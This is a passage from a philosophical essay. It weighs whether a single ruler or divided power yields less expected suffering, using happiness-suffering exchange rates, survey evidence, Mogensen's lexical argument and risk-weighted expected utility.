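To measure N-ratios, Althaus proposes asking how many people in a utopia it would take to justify creating a world in which 100 others suffer extremely. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put similar questions to Americans online. In one study, 474 people imagined a world where each person felt either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. On average, they said that about 75 per cent would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, a ratio of 3 to 1. People who answered the same question about the share of happy time within each life gave almost the same figure, so respondents did not share the view that trades between people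 need a higher ratio than trades within a life.

Part of this asymmetry may come from a belief that torture is more intense than love. In another study, 278 people accepted that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants would consider an hour of each neutral overall. The average answer was lower, at about 61 per cent, or roughly 1.5 to 1, and the most common answer was 51 per cent. A further study found no asymmetry. Its participants thought that adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral people was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad.

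These answers are poor guides to anyone's k, because the participants seem to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people however intense the happiness or suffering was. One of the studies used a scale on which extreme suffering was −100 and mild happiness was +1. Someone who gave equal weight to each point of suffering and happiness would need about 99 per cent of people to be mildly happy to make up for the rest, but the average answer was 82 per cent. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, about 1 per cent should have been enough, but the average answer was 62 per cent.

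Reinstein summarises two reviews of this research for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of academic work. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspects that the wording created the asymmetry. If people also required a large majority to be unhappy before calling a world bad overall, they would only be showing caution about either judgement. The other reviewer objects that an average of very different moral views may not match anyone's view.

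People give much higher rates when asked how they would act. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study in which 172 people, on average, wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. In another survey, of 99 people, about 45 per cent said that no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. Taken at face value, that answer implies an unlimited k for extreme suffering, though some respondents may simply have recoiled from the offer.

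The method also affects results in related research. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people in the UK how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. In the median answers, a gain near the bottom of the scale was about twice as important as one at the top. Other researchers used gambles to measure a similar preference and found a ratio between 8 and 50. These ratios measure the priority people give to the badly off, not an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, but they make it less surprising that estimates of k range from 1.5 to more than 100.

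People's rates may also depend on the size of the population. In the research by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but on average they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. When the civilisations were unhappy, they preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the numbers rose. Worries about overpopulation may have influenced them, although the question ruled overpopulation out. Someone who really holds this view has no single k. In a future that spans galaxies, they would give extra happiness very little weight and extra suffering full weight.

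### A paradise with 1 per cent in misery

Gloor compares several imaginary futures of equal length. In "business as usual", life continues on Earth much as it is today. In "astronomical suffering", a vast population spreads through space, with 90 per cent of it in medium-intensity suffering and 10 per cent in strong or unbearable suffering. "Small paradise" stays on Earth and "astronomical paradise" fills many galaxies, and neither contains any suffering. Gloor also includes a "flawed paradise", in which most lives are happy but 1 per cent are constant misery. This resembles a pluralistic future in which malign actors hold 1 per cent of resources.

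On upside-focused views, the flawed paradise is nearly as good as astronomical paradise. On weakly downside-focused views, it is about as good as business as usual, because the misery roughly cancels the happiness. On strongly downside-focused views, it is well on the way towards astronomical suffering. The model gives a similar result. The value of business as usual, whether positive or negative, is almost zero on a cosmic scale, and if g and b are equal, the flawed paradise is also worth nothing at a k of 99. Gloor counts a view as downside-focused from a k of about 100, or perhaps 1,000, when extreme suffering is weighed against the best happiness.

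Sole rule is not in this ranking because it is a gamble between futures. If a benign ruler would create astronomical paradise and a malign one would fill the universe with misery, sole rule with a 1 per cent chance of a malign ruler ties with the flawed paradise at every k, as in the baseline model. A strongly downside-focused person who is appalled by the flawed paradise should be equally appalled by sole rule, unless the chance of misery is lower or the person cares about more than averages.

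### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Some people reject the idea of a finite k for torture. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives an argument that they may be right, although Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. It has five premises:

1. For any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
2. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
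3. Adding the same people to two populations does not change which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
5. However many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the world worse overall, even if each of the bad lives is only slightly bad.

The first step in the argument is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion million, which contradicts the fourth premise.

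By the fifth premise, adding any number of happy lives makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together. So adding the happy lives with a single tortured life also makes the world worse, however many happy lives there are and however good they are.

This is a version of the lexical threshold view. Mogensen thinks the view's most serious problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, and offers two ways to soften this. We could set the threshold for a tortured life so low that perhaps nobody will ever live one, and we could also have reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on how good the future is. The first defence helps little in a pluralistic future with malign power holders, because some of them would use advanced technology to make lives as bad as they could.

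Dropping the first premise does not help much either. The argument then shows that some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites an estimate that 10^28 people will live in the future, so ten billion would be only one in a billion billion of them. A malign minority with 1 per cent of the resources could easily create more tortured lives than that.

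One reply denies the fourth premise and accepts that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Many philosophers, though not all, find this repugnant. A more promising reply denies the fifth premise by measuring each life with two numbers. The first covers what is deeply important, such as autonomy and meaning, and the second covers lesser pleasures and pains. When we compare populations, the second totals matter only if the first totals are equal. Suppose an excellent life scores +1 on the first number, a slightly bad life scores 0, and a tortured life scores −100. No number of slightly bad lives can then outweigh one excellent life, but 101 excellent lives can outweigh a tortured one. Torture keeps its special importance, and k is finite again. But this view implies that a single excellent life would justify creating any number of lives that are barely not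 worth living, and Mogensen suggests that billions of chickens might have such lives.

Mogensen's conclusion and this reply affect the comparison of sole and divided power in the same way. If no number of slightly bad lives is as bad as one tortured life, then digital workers whose lives are only slightly bad hardly count beside the victims of torture. In the previous section, sole rule was safer because rivalry led holders to mistreat digital workers. If those workers' lives were only just not worth living, that advantage would disappear and the greater risk of torture under a sole ruler would make sole rule worse, though threats that end in torture would still count in full.

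Mogensen's argument ranks outcomes that are certain to happen. It provides no way to compare a small chance of many tortured lives with the certainty of a few. Someone who wants the smallest expected number of tortured lives has to compare q·b_S with m·b_P, just as an absolute negative utilitarian does. The answer can be different on views where harm does not increase in proportion to the number of tortured lives.

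### The break-even rule

When the toy model lets the two orders differ, its formulas rearrange into a simple rule. Dividing power has the higher expected value if:

k(q·b_S − m·b_P) > (1 − q)g_S − (1 − m)g_P

The left side is the suffering that dividing power prevents, weighted by k, and the right side is the amount by which dividing power reduces happiness. Either side can be negative. If dividing power causes more suffering than it prevents, the left side falls as k rises, so a higher k favours the sole ruler.

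Two invented cases show both possibilities. In each, b_S, b_P and g_S are all 1.

In the first case, the contest for supreme power attracts malign people, so q is 5 per cent while m is 1 per cent. Rivalry wastes a fifth of the happiness that ordinary holders could create, so g_P is 0.8. Dividing power is then better if 0.04k > 0.95 − 0.792, which means k is above about 4.

In the second case, careful vetting has cut q to 0.5 per cent while m is still 1 per cent. Central control stifles new ideas, so a divided world is a fifth more productive and g_P is 1.2. The rule becomes −0.005k > 0.995 − 1.188, so dividing power is better only if k is below about 39.

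| Exchange rate (k) | First case: singleton | First case: pluralistic future | Second case: singleton | Second case: pluralistic future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 100 | −4.05 | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | −49.05 | −9.21 | −4.01 | −8.81 |

A person with a k of 3, the average rate for love against torture in the survey, would choose the sole ruler in the first case and divided power in the second. A person with a k of 100, the average in the pilot study, would make the opposite choice in both cases. Caring more about suffering therefore moves the decision towards whichever order has less expected suffering, which depends on q, m, b_S and b_P.

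Happiness matters less as the exchange rate k rises. At a k of 1,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the expected malign share matters as much as all the happiness that a benign sole ruler could create. In the limit, happiness has no weight against suffering, which is what absolute and lexical negative utilitarians already believe. But a high k does not make the choice easier, because nobody can estimate q or m to within a tenth of a percentage point.

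A fairly small k is enough to reach the limit. Suppose that q is 4 per cent and m is 1 per cent, the earlier middle guesses, and that neighbours prevent half the harm malign holders would otherwise do. The left side of the rule is then 0.035k and, with g_S at 1, the right side is at most 0.96. Anyone with a k above about 27 should therefore prefer divided power, even if rivalry destroyed all the happiness the other holders could have created. But the 0.035 leaves out suffering from threats and neglect. If divided power added enough of it, a high k would favour sole rule instead.

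### Better than nothing, or better than the alternative

Whether a future with a malign minority is better than no future at all is a different question from whether it is better than a singleton. A future is better than nothing if its happiness exceeds k times its suffering. The answers in the two invented cases are:

| Comparison | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic future is better than no future | k below 79 | k below 119 |
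| Singleton is better than no future | k below 19 | k below 199 |
| Pluralistic future is better than singleton | k above 4 | k below 39 |

In the first case, someone with a k of 50 would welcome the pluralistic future and think the singleton worse than nothing. In the second case, someone with a k of 150 would welcome the singleton and think the pluralistic future worse than nothing. With a k of 1,000, both futures are worse than nothing in both cases, but the pluralistic future is still less bad in the first case and the singleton is still less bad in the second.

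It is easy to confuse whether a pluralistic future is better than an empty universe with whether it is better than a future under a sole ruler. Someone who hears that 1 per cent of a pluralistic future would be in torment may decide that no amount of happiness could justify it, and conclude that power should not be shared, without considering that the alternative is a sole ruler rather than an empty universe. Someone with a k of 50 could approve of the pluralistic future in the second case because its happiness far outweighs its suffering, and overlook that a well-vetted sole ruler would be better still by their own standards.

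A preference for no future is also not a reason to cause extinction. Gloor argues that downside-focused people should not try to make extinction more likely, because they have strong reasons to cooperate with the many people who want humanity to survive, and there are more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. If humanity survives, someone who thinks every likely future is worse than nothing still has to compare q·b_S with m·b_P.

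## Whether a certain small harm is better than a small chance of a total one

If malign actors are certain to hold 1 per cent of a divided world, and a sole ruler has a 1 per cent chance of being malign, the two cases are equally bad under the baseline model. Many people will still feel that one is worse than the other.

Insurance shows where such a preference could come from. A householder might pay £1,000 to insure a £300,000 house against a 1 in 400 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only £750. This makes sense if losing the whole house would hurt more than 400 times as much as losing £1,000, or if the householder dislikes risk itself. Similarly, total malign control might be more than a hundred times as bad as malign control of 1 per cent. Even if it is exactly a hundred times as bad, an unlikely catastrophe might deserve more weight than its probability alone would justify.

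### Does the last victim count for more than the first?

In the table, total malign control has a badness of 1 and no malign control has a badness of 0. An earlier section covered how much suffering a given share of resources could produce. Here the suffering is always proportional to the malign share, and the question is how bad that suffering is.

| How badness rises with the malign share | Certain 1% share | 1% chance of total control | Which is better | Sole rule is better if q is below |
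|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither | 1% |
| With its square | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Divided power, by a factor of 100 | 0.01% |
| With its square root | 0.1 | 0.01 | Sole rule, by a factor of 10 | 10% |
| Any malign share is as bad as total control | 1 | 0.01 | Sole rule, by a factor of 100 | 100% |

The square suits people who think that losing the last free place is a special kind of disaster, because while most of the world is free, somebody can remember the victims and perhaps rescue them. It also suits people who think the first happy galaxy matters more than the hundredth, but this reason concerns lost happiness, so it will persuade a downside-focused person less.

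The square root suits people who think that the step from no torture to some torture is the largest. On this view, a civilisation that knowingly tolerates one torture chamber has already failed, and a second chamber does not make the failure twice as bad. The last row takes this view to its limit, where all that matters is whether any extreme suffering exists. That is 1 per cent likely under a sole ruler and nearly certain in a divided world. Unlike lexical negative utilitarianism, this extreme version doesn't treat more suffering as worse, so once one person is in agony, it gives no reason to spare a second.

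The obvious objection to every curve is that a victim's pain is just as bad however many other people are in pain. If badness grows with the square of the share of the world that has fallen, the last hundredth to fall adds 199 times as much badness as the first, even though the victims in both suffer equally. If it grows with the square root, the first hundredth adds about 20 times as much as the last.

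This objection relies on *separability*, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, defines as the principle that we may ignore people whose welfare and existence are unaffected when we compare two outcomes. If separability holds, the badness of one more victim can't depend on how many there are already, and the two options are tied again. But Barrington argues that, given modest further assumptions, separability conflicts with the idea that some amount of an important good is better than any amount of a trivial one. People who think that torture is worse than any number of pinpricks hold the corresponding idea about harms, so they may not be able to rely on separability.

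A defender of the square could reply that victims in a fully captured world suffer more because they have no hope of rescue. That may be true, but b_S already covers how much suffering a malign sole ruler causes per unit of resources, so including this effect in the curve would count it twice.

### Giving the worst outcome extra weight

People can also prefer the certain small harm without thinking that badness grows out of proportion to the amount of harm. In orthodox decision theory, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) argues for *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory in which a rational person may also have an attitude to risk that is separate from how much they value the outcomes.

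The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since one is sure to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the score is:

worst + r(p) × (better − worst)

If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability. In Buchak's example, a risky job at a start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull, stable job has 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value falls to 3.10 and the stable job's stays at 4.

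Now let total malign control be worth −100 and no malign control 0, with badness in proportion to the malign share. A sole ruler with a 1 per cent chance of being malign scores:

−100 + 0.99² × 100 = −1.99

The certain share has only one outcome, so it scores −1 and is better. p² is the chance that two independent draws both turn out well, so a person with this attitude values the gamble as if they had to draw two rulers and live under the worse one.

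Such a person would accept sole control only if −100 + (1 − q)² × 100 were above −1, which means that q would have to be below about 0.5 per cent. Other attitudes give other limits:

| Attitude to risk | Score of a sole ruler when q is 1% | Sole rule is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (neutral) | −1.00 | 1% |
| r(p) = p^1.5 | −1.50 | 0.67% |
| r(p) = p² | −1.99 | 0.50% |
| r(p) = p^2.58 | −2.56 | 0.39% |

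The last row is close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks one may reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. That ratio makes r(0.5) equal to one sixth, as does r(p) = p^2.58.

In this table, risk aversion moves the limit on q only from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, whereas the different curves moved it from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent. But a limit on how someone treats even chances doesn't determine how they treat a 1 per cent chance. Someone with an r(0.5) of one sixth could have an r(0.99) of only 0.9, and would then score the sole ruler at −10.

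Risk aversion also counts against a divided world that might not last. If that world had a 0.5 per cent chance of falling to a malign conqueror and a 1 per cent malign share otherwise, its score with r(p) = p² would be −100 + 0.995² × 99, or about −1.99, and it would lose its advantage over the sole ruler.

### Taking risks with other people's lives

A person may be as cautious as they like with their own life, but whoever chooses between these two orders chooses for everyone. Buchak proposes a rule for such cases, which Pettigrew (2022) quotes and then revises in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* The rule is that we should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that nobody can fairly complain that we gambled with their life.

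Pettigrew supports a weaker rule with the case of eight hikers roped together below a dangerous summit. If the leader falls, they will all be badly injured. Five would want to go on and three would not, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's preferences deserve extra weight when a choice could cause harm. That weight doesn't amount to a veto, since a government may build nuclear power stations over the objections of its most cautious citizens. But most people are averse to risk, so Pettigrew concludes that choices about the long-run future should probably be cautious.

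In the worst future Pettigrew models, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, most of them in unremitting pain, "perhaps because they are enslaved to serve the interests of a small oligarchy". The best future has as many people, living superb lives. Pettigrew gives the best future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the worst 1 in 10 million. With r(p) = p^1.5, the worst still gets nearly five times the weight of the best, and a painless end to humanity ranks above an effort to prevent extinction. Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to people who give priority to the long-run future, not as a reason to hasten extinction.

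Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person has better options, such as working directly against dangers like permanent totalitarianism. That would make a miserable future less likely without giving up the good ones. Dividing power might be one way to do it.

They also doubt that cautious people deserve extra weight. Someone who would have welcomed a gamble can complain that we were too careful, and it is unclear why that complaint should count for less. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the hikers' case better. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is. This duty helps little in choosing between one ruler and many, because the victims would not have consented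 to either.

Our choices also affect future people's attitudes to risk, which raises a further problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a timid child with an uncertain life now, or a bold child with a merely satisfactory life later. Waiting is better by the timid child's attitude to risk, and not waiting is better by the bold child's, so whichever child the parent has, the other choice was the right one. Similarly, a competitive world of many power holders might produce bold people who would have preferred to gamble on one ruler, while an empire might produce timid people who would have preferred to divide power.

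Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means considering each person's own prospects, not everyone's total welfare. But someone who exists in only some possible futures has no welfare in the others, so their overall prospects are undefined. This is a serious gap when comparing risks from malign power holders, because many of their victims would be digital minds they had created.

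*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) distinguishes valuing safety for its own sake from being cautious in how one pursues other goals. If people's caution is only of the second kind, someone who wants them to fare well has no obvious reason to copy it.

Studies of how people choose for others have mixed results, and even consistent results would not show how people ought to choose. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a review by Pavel Atanasov of 18 studies with 4,784 participants. People were more cautious for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but not when they could only gain. Thoma cites another review that found more caution in some settings and less in others.

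Risk aversion can conflict with concern about suffering, as an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh shows. Civilisations on two planets have a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias, and otherwise both become utopias. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an empty planet 0. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia there, but it also halves the chance of a utopia, so with the risk function r(p) = p², waiting scores −15.5 and ending now scores −2. Someone who used the same function but gave utopia no value would wait, because waiting would then score about −28 and ending now −51.

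### When many others face the same gamble

The strongest arguments for ignoring risk appeal to the long run. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 patients for certain or take an even chance of saving all or none. Many people would save the 400. But if health agencies face hundreds of independent choices like this, always taking the risk will almost certainly save more lives, and only an extraordinarily cautious person would reject that policy. Zhao argues that each choice should follow the best policy for the whole series.

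Zhao's argument gives little reason to reject insurance against total capture, because a permanent tyranny leaves no later decisions in which better luck could make up for the loss. Zhao also excludes choices that impose a risk of harm on people. And because the argument favours the option with the higher expected value, it cannot decide between options whose expected values are equal.

The series could be much longer if other civilisations face the same choice. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, notes that leading theories of cosmology imply an infinite universe with infinitely many decision-makers like us. Under *evidential decision theory*, which underlies evidential cooperation in large worlds, we should evaluate our choice as if all of them were making it too. Suppose that 10,000 similar civilisations each accept a sole ruler with an independent 1 per cent chance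 of being malign. About 100 of them will get malign rulers, so malign actors will control about 1 per cent of the total, much as if all 10,000 had divided power. With r(p) = p², the score per civilisation is about −1.06 instead of −1.99.

The remaining difference matters only when the options are tied or nearly tied. Wilkinson points out that when two options have exactly equal expected value, a risk-averse person can still prefer the safer one for any finite number of repetitions. With infinitely many, neither option is better. The argument also fails for anyone who counts only the effects their choice causes.

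A large universe weakens the case for curved badness even without evidential decision theory. Wilkinson notes that when a world contains a lot of value, moral theories that do not simply add up welfare have much the same implications as those that do. Likewise, if distant civilisations already contain vast suffering, ours can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. If all that matters is whether extreme suffering exists anywhere, our choice probably makes no difference, because such suffering would exist anyway.

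### Certain victims and possible victims

Dividing power can look unfair because a divided world with malign power holders is certain to have victims, whereas under a sole ruler everyone faces the same small risk.

How unfair a divided world is depends on how its victims are chosen. If a lottery decides where people live, each person has a 1 per cent chance of ending up in malign territory, the same chance they would face of living under a malign sole ruler. If birth decides it, some people are certain to live under a malign ruler and the rest are safe. Thoma describes a dispute among *contractualists*, who hold that rules must be justifiable to each person. Some ask whether each person could accept the gamble beforehand, while others ask whether each could accept the outcome afterwards. By the first test, the lottery is as easy to justify as a sole ruler, and assignment by birth is much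 harder to justify. By the second, a divided world always has victims who can object, while a world under one ruler probably has none.

Harm to a few people can also deserve extra weight for the same reason as harm in an unlikely outcome. Buchak argues that the interests of worse-off people should get more weight, because cautious people would choose this if they did not know their position in society. Suppose we use p² for this too, with p now the share of people who escape torment. A divided world in which 1 per cent of people are at −100 and the rest at 0 then scores −1.99, the same as the gamble on a sole ruler.

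| What gets extra weight | Divided world | Sole ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| Unlikely catastrophes | −1 | −1.99 |
| The worst-off people | −1.99 | −1 |
| Both | −1.99 | −1.99 |

Someone who is cautious about risk but indifferent to how harm is distributed should prefer divided power. Someone who is neutral about risk but gives priority to the worst off should prefer a sole ruler, since a tyrant who torments everyone leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. If both concerns have equal force, they cancel out. People who did not know what position they would hold would also have no preference, because they would face a 1 per cent chance of torment either way.

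That last result requires the assumption that they have an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, notes that Buchak's defence depends on a version of this assumption. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's approach can override preferences that everyone shares and can favour choices guaranteed to produce a worse distribution.

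The comparison also assumes that the same people would exist under both orders. If a sadist creates a digital mind to torment it, that mind never had a 99 per cent chance of a better life, so no lottery over territories could have been fair to it.
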